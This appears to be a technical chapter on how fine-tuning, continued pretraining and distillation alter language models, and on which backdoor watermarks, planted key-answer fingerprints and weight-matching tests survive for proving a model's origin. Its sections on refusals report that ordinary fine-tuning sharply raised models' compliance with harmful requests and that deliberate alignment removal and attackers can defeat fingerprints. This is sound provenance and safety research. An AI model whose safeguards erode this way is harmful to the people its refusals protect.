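ModelBest's further training gave MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 abilities that Llama 3 lacked, such as reading bamboo slips. Adding noise can't do that, because it changes the weights at random.

### One step of training

Training repeats one operation many times. The training program runs some examples through the network, works out the gradient $g$ (the slope of the loss for each weight), and moves every weight a little way downhill:

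$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g.$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step.

The slope for each total in a classifier's last layer is the network's probability for that label minus the target, which is 1 for the label in the training data and 0 for the others. The digit reader gave the blurry seven a probability of 0.90 for "7" and 0.10 for "1". If its label in the training data is "7", the slopes are −0.10 and 0.10, so the network changes little. If its label is "1", the slopes are 0.90 and −0.90, which are nine times as large and push the network in the opposite direction.

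A short step of length $s$ down the gradient $g$ lowers the loss on the new data by about $s\lVert g\rVert$. A random step of the same length changes it by only about $s\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{n}$, up or down, where $n$ is the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 89,000, so the random step's effect is about 89,000 times smaller. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal while changing its weights very little.

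Continued training harms performance on the old task mostly through the curvature of the loss, as noise does. But noise moves the weights in all directions, and the loss is nearly flat along most of them, while training moves the weights in only a few directions, and the loss may be steep along some of these.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, with an old-task loss of $2(w-1)^2$ and a new-task loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1.5)^2$. The owner trained it to $w=1$, which minimizes the old-task loss. Someone then trains it on the new task alone at a learning rate of 0.1, so each step moves $w$ a tenth of the way to 1.5.

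| Steps | Weight | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 1.26 | 0.136 | 0.029 |
| 22 | 1.45 | 0.406 | 0.001 |
| Very many | 1.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

The first seven training steps bring 77% of the possible improvement on the new task but only 27% of the eventual loss of performance on the old one, so most of the loss comes with the remaining 23% of the improvement.

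Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar tradeoff in a real language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions with many combinations of settings and measured nine older abilities before and after. The combination with the best overall balance raised the chemistry score by 34.6 percentage points and lowered the score on the older abilities by 1.4. The combination with the highest chemistry score raised it by another 2.2 points but lowered the score on the older abilities by another 7.1. Researchers call a severe loss of older abilities catastrophic forgetting.

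If one training example in five came from the old task, the weight in the one-weight model would settle at 1.25 instead of 1.5. The old-task loss would then be 0.125, a quarter of its value without the old examples.

### How far the weights travel

How far continued training moves a model's weights depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the data. Many people train language models with AdamW, a method that rescales the gradient so that each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used it to train all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. If every step moved a weight in the same direction, it would move about 0.004 in total, a fifth of a typical weight of 0.02. If the steps went up and down at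 random, it would move about 0.0003, or 1.4% of a typical weight. Weights therefore move further when the data keep pushing them in the same direction than when the pushes cancel out.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small English models on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. At low learning rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed. Models trained at lower rates forgot less English, but below a certain rate, lowering it further made little difference.

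The one-weight model has only one path to its new optimum, but a real network has many, and the learning rate affects which path it takes. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of a billion weights each. Among copies that fitted the new data equally well, those trained at higher rates did worse on general tests, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original's. Rofin and colleagues explain this by comparing single steps of different sizes. Doubling a step roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, so larger steps cause more rotation for the same improvement.

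Unlike with noise, the distance the weights have moved is therefore a poor guide to damage. Joshi and colleagues measured this distance in several ways, and none of the measures separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't. Changes in the model's answers may be a better guide. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on the new task reliably predicts forgetting, although much of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two in language models, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

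### Why a fine-tuned copy stays near its parent

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) separately fine-tuned several copies of an image network trained on ordinary photographs, using other pictures such as chest X-rays or quick drawings. They blended the weights of two fine-tuned copies in small steps, from all of one to all of the other, and tested each blend. Performance never dropped along the way. Blends of networks trained from random weights performed much worse than either original network, even if both had started from the same random weights.

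The loss barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the straight line between them minus the average loss at its ends. Two fine-tuned copies with no barrier between them lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. They probably stay there because training on the new task starts with features that are already useful, such as detectors for edges and shapes, so the weights need only small adjustments. The fine-tuned copies also made similar mistakes and lay much closer together than networks trained from scratch.

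Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, repeated the blending test on language models. They trained copies of three small Qwen 3.5 models on mathematics, code, instruction following, several languages and safety. The loss barriers between copies grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even after five times the optimal number of steps for the new task. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, the worst blend could have a perplexity about 42% higher than the copies themselves, so the copies share a region but the loss varies within it. They trained only light adapters, which restrict how the weights can change, and they suspect that this restriction kept the copies in the same region.

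Those tests compare models fine-tuned from the same parent, whereas Chen and colleagues moved the weights of a parent, Qwen2.5-7B, towards those of its fine-tuned copies. Refusals of harmful requests held up about as well as they did under random noise when the weights moved towards a version that the Qwen team had fine-tuned on data similar to the original's. The safe region was narrower in the direction of a copy trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Refusals collapsed quickly in the direction of a copy trained on harmful examples, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived, so a copy can leave the low-loss region for one ability while staying in it for most others.

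### Skills gained and lost

Forgetting varies widely with the data and the settings. With the best-balanced settings, Joshi and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B gained 23.3 points on American bar exam questions but lost 9.9 on older abilities, a far worse trade-off than for chemistry. Most of the losses were in tasks where the model must write something, such as code, worked mathematics or an answer in a prescribed format. Multiple-choice scores fell much less, which suggests that the model kept some of the knowledge but became worse at using it.

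Training on narrow data can do much more harm. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. In one test, the model had to point out when a query was not about food. The original Qwen3-8B did so 99.6% of the time, while a copy trained on nutrition did so 10.7% of the time.

Average scores can also hide forgetting, because new correct answers offset lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. An owner who compares models' mistakes needs this kind of count.

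### Style and refusals

A copy may sound different even if its test scores barely move. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on mixtures of half general and half legal or medical data. The largest, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, scored 0.4% higher on a hard knowledge test but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages after training on the legal mixture. The table shows how much the legal mixture changed each model family relative to the originals.

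| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Share of the relevant points covered | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

The Llama and Gemma copies wrote much shorter and plainer answers, so a difference in style is weak evidence that a suspect model has a separate origin. Preference training, which uses data marking the better of two answers, changed the models much less than training on model answers did.

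Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, none of which encouraged harmful answers, and then sent them harmful requests. In 84 of 138 fine-tuned copies, the share of these requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After light fine-tuning on general instructions or coding tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%, and after full fine-tuning, with 54% to 84%.

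Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, perhaps because this data doesn't teach a model to comply with every request. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which became much more compliant after training on GSM8K, the school mathematics set. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses from the same mathematics data in Llama 3.1 8B, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the conflict. Chance also plays a part, since repeating a run with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

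The fine-tuned copies could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the copies. At the last token of the request, it worked almost perfectly in all 138 copies. At the last token before the answer, the activity for many harmful requests was more like that for harmless ones than it had been in the original, especially when the copy went on to answer them. This doesn't prove that the shift made the copies comply, but it shows that a copy can behave very differently from the original while keeping much of its internal organisation.

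### Adapters, full fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, the addition might be the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in $W$, or 0.8% as many. Adding $BA$ to $W$ can still change every weight, but each row of the change is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of $A$.

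A model fine-tuned with LoRA often forgets less than a fully fine-tuned one, partly because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Thede and colleagues found that larger adapters improved the legal skills more and damaged the other abilities more. LoRA doesn't always reduce forgetting, however. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical text, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

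Training a small adapter can leave a model's general scores nearly unchanged. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a programming language for algebra, using an adapter with 0.5% as many parameters as the model. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 76.5% to 73.9%. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.0% to 90.5%, a difference of only three problems out of 200, and its score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem out of 164.

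Continued pretraining uses far more text and usually changes all the weights, but it needn't cause more forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models on newer text to answer questions about recent events. Their average score on general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original models' average, and the largest drop on any of the 13 tests was six points. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) likewise found no catastrophic forgetting on German general-knowledge tests after training on clinical text. Broad text probably resembles the model's original training data, so much of the continued training repeats what the model has already learned.

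Continued training on specialised text has clearer side effects. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in versions of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining on code or mathematics. The mathematics models forgot more, while the coding models also became worse at following instructions. When asked who was president of the United States, for example, a coding model might answer and then add a block of code.

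### Wrong labels and missing data

Someone who only wants to change the weights might train on arbitrary data. Random labels are a poor choice, because the gradients are largest on examples the network had classified confidently and correctly. With ten digits, about nine in ten random labels are wrong, and the expected loss is lowest when the network gives every digit a probability of 10%. With enough training, the network may also memorise the individual wrong labels.

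A minority of wrong labels does less damage. If 40% of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong, the best prediction still gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so in principle accuracy need not fall, though in practice it often does. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) deliberately reversed some of the labels when training three language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

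| Model | Correct labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% |

Spelling and grammar errors in the reviews made almost no difference, so strange inputs do much less harm than wrong answers. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) seems to contradict this, because training on mislabelled Amazon reviews gave about the same scores on other tasks as training on correctly labelled ones. But the wrong labels had little accuracy to reduce, since both models scored about 49% on film reviews, no better than guessing between positive and negative, and under 5% on school mathematics.

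Training on correct labels can still damage a model's old skills if the labels cover only a new task. The gradient on that data contains no information about the old task, so training doesn't correct the weights when an old skill gets worse. The owner can avoid this by mixing in some of the original training data, which a thief usually doesn't have.

Even a little original data helps a lot. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained language models of up to 1.27 billion weights on specialised text and measured how much their loss on the original text rose. Most of the rise followed

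$$A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of new text, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the share of original data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. Larger models forget less, and more new text means more forgetting. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544, so 1% of original data has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger, and the damage in this formula falls to about a quarter. For mathematics problems, which differ more from the original text, it falls to less than a twentieth.

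A language model can generate text resembling what it learned from, which partly makes up for the lack of original data. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting by training on new data while penalising changes in the model's predictions on its own generated text. The model still needs spare capacity, and a tiny one that had already seen 17,000 tokens per weight could not learn Spanish without losing English. The penalty also applies to changes that would correct a wrong prediction, so it probably preserves many of the inherited mistakes along with the skills.

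## Which signs of origin survive continued training?

A thief who trains a stolen copy further rarely uses data connected with the owner's mark, so the training seldom counteracts the mark directly. But the new data don't reinforce the mark either, so it can fade. How quickly it fades depends mostly on how the owner planted it. The fingerprints that ordinary training leaves in the weights can last much longer. In one test, they were still detectable after trillions of tokens of further training.

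### Secret pictures with preset labels

An early kind of watermark for image classifiers is a backdoor, a set of secret inputs for which the owner trains the network to give preset wrong answers. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) assigned random labels, such as "automobile", to 100 abstract pictures and mixed two of the pictures into every batch of training images. The network learned all 100 labels, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed (93.8%, against 93.4% without the mark). An unmarked network matched 7 of the 100 labels, about as many as guessing among ten possible labels would.

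Adi and colleagues then trained the marked networks again on the original kind of data, for as long as the first training had lasted. Networks trained on the secret pictures from the start still recognised nearly all of them. The mark was less secure in networks trained on the pictures only after their ordinary training. When a rival added a second set of secret pictures to a marked network, further training weakened the rival's mark and left the owner's intact, which could help show who marked the network first.

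Training on new data did more damage. The table shows how many of the 100 secret pictures the networks still recognised, and the number that an unrelated network would match by chance. CIFAR, STL-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of photographs.

| Original data | Further training on | Still recognised | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 100 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 72 | 10 |
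| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 62 | 1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 24 | 0.1 |

Even 24 matches are overwhelming evidence, because with 1,000 possible labels the probability of matching that many by luck is about 10⁻⁴⁹. This calculation assumes that the owner chose the labels at random before seeing the suspect model, so Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a sealed record of the pictures and labels in advance.

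The test on new data can require the suspect model's file, however. A network retrained for a new task usually gets a new last layer with new labels, and it can't output "automobile" if that label no longer exists. Adi and colleagues put the original last layer back before they checked for the mark, which an owner who can only query the suspect model can't do.

### Thousands of keys in a language model

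A language model usually keeps its vocabulary when someone fine-tunes it, so the owner can still prompt it for a preset answer. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted thousands of such question-and-answer pairs. Each question, or key, is the beginning of an ordinary English sentence. To choose the answer, the owner ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. One key is a sentence about proteins that breaks off after "a vital role", and its planted answer begins with "as" instead of the obvious "in".

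Each planted answer is unusual but sensible. The unmarked model already gives the planted tokens an average probability of 1.4%, so the owner doesn't have to change the model much to make them the top choice. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 prompt-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss on standard tests.

To test how many pairs would survive, the researchers planted 1,024 of them, fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, and checked whether each planted token was still the most probable one. They compared pairs that had sensible answers with pairs that had completely random ones. They also tried planting the pairs more gently, by repeatedly pulling the weights back towards the original and mixing in ordinary text.

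| Planted answers | Planting | Average test score | Keys that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Gentle | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible | Ordinary | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible | Gentle | 61.1 | 77% |

Gentle planting makes the mark weaker, but Nasery and colleagues chose it because it preserves more of the model's abilities, which they put first. The 77% of keys that still matched after fine-tuning are more than enough for a test. An unrelated model would match at most a third of the keys on average, because its outputs don't depend on which of the three candidate tokens the owner picked. Nasery and colleagues prove that requiring 401 matches out of 1,024 would keep the false positive rate below 0.1%, and the fine-tuned model still had about 790.

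With 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived. As the owner plants more pairs, a smaller share survives, but the number of surviving pairs still rises. The pairs that disappeared tended to be those the marked model had learned least firmly. Training on mathematics erased fewer pairs than training on Alpaca, even with a similar amount of data. Nasery and colleagues suspect this is because mathematics problems look less like the keys, so learning to answer them interferes less.

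### A signal spread over a whole language

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues slightly change a model's word choices throughout one subject area, rather than planting particular answers. In their main experiments, that area is anything in French.

At each step, a secret key and the previous token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the rest is "red". The owner makes a frozen version of the model that adds 4 to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by about 55. The owner then trains the released model to imitate this version on French text and the unmarked original on all other text. This training is a form of distillation, so signals of this kind can pass from a teacher to a student.

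To test a suspect, the owner asks it 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. An unmarked model should choose green tokens about a quarter of the time. If $n$ is the number of tokens counted, $\gamma$ the expected share of green tokens and $\hat\gamma$ the share found, the score is essentially

$$z=\frac{\hat{\gamma}-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}}.$$

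Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on two general sets of questions and answers and one set of mathematics problems, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They found the mark in all 18 resulting copies in each of five repeated tests, with the false positive rate set at 0.1%. They also found it after fine-tuning on French conversations, although this weakened the signal in each answer.

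In Gloaguen and colleagues' version, Nasery and colleagues' method passed the test in only one of the 18 copies. This result isn't directly comparable with the 77% survival rate, because Nasery and colleagues counted individual keys and checked only a single token. Gloaguen and colleagues planted longer answers, counted a key only if the whole answer matched, and required 401 matches for a pass. They also fine-tuned with twice the learning rate. One changed token stops a long answer from matching, so the longer answers probably explain much of the difference.

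### Why memorised pairs fade faster

A memorised answer is easy to lose because the test treats it as all or nothing. Suppose the planted token has a probability of 40% and the next most likely token has 35%. If fine-tuning swaps these probabilities, the model outputs the other token and the test counts the key as lost. The planted token is still far more likely than it was in the unmarked model, but a test that checks only the model's answer can't detect this.

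The French watermark can become much weaker and still be detectable, because the owner can collect more text. If fine-tuning has reduced the share of green tokens to 27%, just above the expected 25%, one answer of 200 tokens gives a score of about 0.65, which could easily occur by chance. If 1,000 answers provide 50,000 tokens after excluding repeats of the same two neighbouring tokens, the score is about 10.3, far too high to be explained by chance. Planting more pairs also helps, but each pair can be used only once, while the owner can keep asking new questions in French.

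Gloaguen and colleagues also marked a model in everything it wrote, and were surprised that fine-tuning weakened this mark more than the one confined to French. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on unmarked English text teaches a model to stop favouring green tokens in English, which affects a mark covering all languages more directly than one that is only in French.

The mark makes the model's French worse. An AI judge scored the French answers of the marked Llama 3.1 8B at 4.8 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the original, although accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 63%. A weaker mark would do less harm, but the owner would have to ask more questions to detect it.

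### Matching the weights before comparing them

An owner who planted no identifying mark in a model can still compare weights. The cosine test described earlier works well after light fine-tuning, but years of development can leave a descendant with a different vocabulary, a different number of layers, or only some of its ancestor's neurons. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases. It uses each model's query and key matrices and its embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token.

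1. The examiner takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and arranges each model's embeddings in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each position in the list.
2. The examiner computes the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other, ignoring minus signs. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A negative similarity within a pair means that the signs in that column are reversed.
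3. The examiner applies the same reordering and sign changes to the query and key matrices of one model. This works because every layer uses the same list of positions as the embeddings, so there is no need to match neurons layer by layer.
4. The examiner compares the matrices with a version of CKA, which rotation and scaling don't affect, and averages the results. If the models have different numbers of layers, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the layers first.

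The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

CKA can give unrelated models high scores, partly because of a bias that appears when the samples are few and the lists of numbers are long. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this bias in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, using two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers. Standard CKA gave them a similarity of 0.976, and a corrected version gave 0.001. Zeng and colleagues use the corrected version. Their 90 pairs of unrelated models scored less than 0.5% on average, and the highest score was 1.5%.

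Zeng and colleagues also tested 60 models against their known ancestors, ten for each kind of later development. Upcycling builds a larger model by copying parts of a smaller one into several "experts", only some of which process each token. Pruning here means cutting out whole parts of a model, usually followed by more training. The paper reports how many standard deviations each pair lies from the unrelated pairs, and the table converts these figures to similarities. The last column shows how many of each ten HuRef, an older weight-based test, identified at a false positive rate of 1%, while AWM identified all 60.

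| Later development | Average similarity | Lowest similarity | Identified by HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 96.6% | 10 |
| Adding images, video or sound | 94.2% | 81.7% | 10 |
| Upcycling | 81.0% | 42.5% | 9 |
| Pruning | 75.3% | 3.8% | 8 |
| Continued pretraining | 61.8% | 38.3% | 5 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples to copy, barely changed the weights. Continued pretraining changed them the most on average. In that group, Qwen2.5-Coder was the least similar to its ancestor, with a score of 38%, after further training on 5.5 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as in Llama 2's entire original training. That score is still about 25 times as high as the score of the closest unrelated pair.

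The weakest result is for a version of Llama 3 pruned to a billion weights. Its similarity is only 3.8%, which is 12 standard deviations from the unrelated pairs, but the highest unrelated score was 1.5%. Zeng and colleagues compared unrelated models only with others of about the same size, so it isn't clear how high an unrelated small model could score against a large one. Pruning alone doesn't explain the low score, because several versions of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights kept a similarity of more than 80%. The amount of training after pruning probably matters more.

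Other tests did worse on the same 60 models. Plain cosine similarity, with no matching, identified 26 of them, but only one of the ten pruned models and none of the upcycled ones. The test at the centre of the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, which compares only the spread of the attention weights in each layer, identified 45.

AWM's perfect record doesn't rule out a false positive rate of one or two in a hundred, because the 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models. Zhu and colleagues' tests calculate an exact probability instead. A high AWM score also doesn't show which model came first, and it may only reflect a shared ancestor, as in the Llama3-V case.

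### How each layer changes the signal

An examiner can run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity rather than their weights. However, unrelated models often look alike when compared at a single layer. Tang and colleagues compared seven unrelated language models using corrected CKA and found similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. The same models with random weights were mostly much less alike, so training seems to make unrelated models represent text in similar ways. One Qwen model was slightly more similar to an unrelated model than to its own chat version.

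Tang and colleagues therefore measure how the activity changes from layer to layer. They call this sequence of changes a computational trajectory. If $h_l$ is the list of numbers that enters layer $l$ at the last token of an input, the relative size of the change is

$$\rho_l=\frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}.$$

A value of 0.2 means the layer changed the list by a fifth of its length. The method also records how much this value differs from the previous layer's, and how far the list has moved from its starting point. All three measurements depend only on lengths, which stay the same if someone reorders the neurons. For each layer, the examiner subtracts the average over 200 inputs, because the variation in a model's response from one input to another identifies the model. The score is the cosine similarity of the remaining numbers.

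The researchers tested 14 source models against 56 candidates from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248. A threshold of 0.5 classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. Six models trained further from Llama 2 7B, including Llemma and the programming model CodeLlama, all scored close to 1, while the cosine similarity of the weights fell clearly for some.

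So trajectories seem to change less than weights during long training, perhaps because many weight changes barely affect what a layer does to ordinary text. But comparing trajectories also separates unrelated models much less clearly than AWM, which scores them close to zero. An examiner who has both files can use both tests, and a suspect model that fails one for a technical reason, such as heavy pruning, may still match on the other.

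A fingerprint can also come from a single learned behaviour. A chat model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference is known as the refusal direction. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that it should be durable, since their fine-tuned copies could still recognise harmful requests. Researchers who proposed the refusal direction as a fingerprint in February 2026 reported that it held under ordinary fine-tuning but weakened when someone deliberately removed the model's alignment, the training that makes it refuse. This is a serious limit because people often remove refusals for reasons unrelated to hiding a copy.

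### When the owner sees only answers

A model's origin is hardest to establish when its owner planted no identifying mark in it and can't get the suspect model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the features customers notice most easily, such as the model's style and how readily it refuses requests. Zeng and colleagues conclude from earlier work that output-based fingerprints are often fragile, and that fine-tuning on instructions or even a new system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) can disrupt them.

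Shared mistakes are better evidence than style, but continued training gradually removes them too. By Godinot and colleagues' bound, the unrelated digit reader in the earlier example would share at most 80 of the original's 160 or so mistakes, while an unaltered copy would share all 160. If continued training changed 40% of the inherited mistakes, the copy would share 96, only about 2.5 standard deviations above 80. The copy's weights might have moved by only a percent or two, and comparing them with the original's would still identify it beyond doubt.

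The owner could make up some of the loss by testing more images, as with the French watermark, but the original model has a fixed, limited set of mistakes to pass on, and a more accurate model has fewer. An owner who expects to have only query access therefore has good reason to plant a mark before release, and to choose one whose evidence accumulates over many answers.

These survival rates come mainly from people training models for ordinary purposes, or from researchers imitating them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) concluded that a determined attacker can defeat many fingerprints that their designers described as robust.

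## What does a distilled model keep and lose of the original?

A distilled student can have entirely new weights, so it learns about the original only through the teacher's outputs. The standard method, from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), relies on the information in the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. For example, a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but even less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

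### Learning from the small probabilities

Suppose a teacher with three labels looks at a seven, and its last layer produces totals of 5 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for "4". An ordinary training label would only give the student the answer "7". The teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, also show that this seven looks more like a 1 than a 4. But the probabilities for "1" and "4" are so small that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every total $v_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

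$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}.$$

| Label | Total | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The student uses the same temperature during training and goes back to $T=1$ afterwards. Its loss combines two goals:

$$L=-\alpha\ln q_y-(1-\alpha)\,T^2\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\ln q_i^{(T)}.$$

$q$ stands for the student's probabilities and $y$ for the correct label. The first term falls as the student gives the correct label a higher probability. The second is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and minimising it is the same as minimising the KL divergence between them. Raising the temperature shrinks the second term's gradients by a factor of roughly $T^2$, so the term is multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small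 $\alpha$, and someone without correct labels can set $\alpha$ to zero.

Suppose the student recognises the seven but swaps the other two labels, with totals of 5, 0 and 2. At $T=1$ the slope for "1" is 0.006 − 0.047, or about −0.04. At $T=4$ it is about −0.42 after the correction, so the push to fix this mistake is about ten times stronger.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST. A large teacher made 67 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network that learned from the labels alone made 146, and one that also matched the teacher's soft targets made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student at first missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for "3" was much too low. After they raised that bias, it got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the correction using the test images, which slightly inflates the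 result, but the student had still learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave "3" for images of other digits.

### Full probabilities or only text

Anyone who holds the stolen weights can compute the full probabilities for any input, but a customer of a paid interface usually sees only the generated text. The textbook chapter on distillation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the soft target then becomes a single token with a probability of 1, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. In the example above, a customer who saw only sampled labels would need an average of about 157 samples of the same image to see "4" once.

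Training a student on the teacher's probabilities does not always work better than training it on the teacher's text alone. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared one method that uses only the text with two that use the probabilities. Only the two that use probabilities made the students better at following instructions, but all three methods did about equally well on mathematics and common sense. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) found no clear benefit from full probabilities, which had an average gain score of 82.0%, compared with 84.2% for sampled tokens.

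Storing full probabilities also takes a lot of space. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that a trillion tokens of text would need 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Keeping only the few most likely tokens saves space but distorts what the student learns. A student trained on only the top three probabilities at each step ended up with a higher loss than one trained without a teacher (3.04 against 2.81).

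### Being right and agreeing with the teacher

Fidelity measures whether the student agrees with the teacher, including when the teacher is wrong, so it matters more than accuracy to an owner looking for inherited mistakes. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed that high accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. They measured fidelity as the share of test images on which student and teacher choose the same label, and also as the KL divergence between their probabilities.

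In one experiment, the teacher was a small image network that classified photographs into 100 categories with 70.5% accuracy. The student had the same design, so in principle it could have copied the teacher perfectly, but it agreed with the teacher on only 77.2% of the test images. Even on the images used for distillation, agreement was only 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The mismatch therefore came from the training process, which reached a different solution. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference (77.1%). Agreement approached 100% only when the student's starting weights already contained a substantial share of the teacher's final weights, and such a student is derived from the stolen file.

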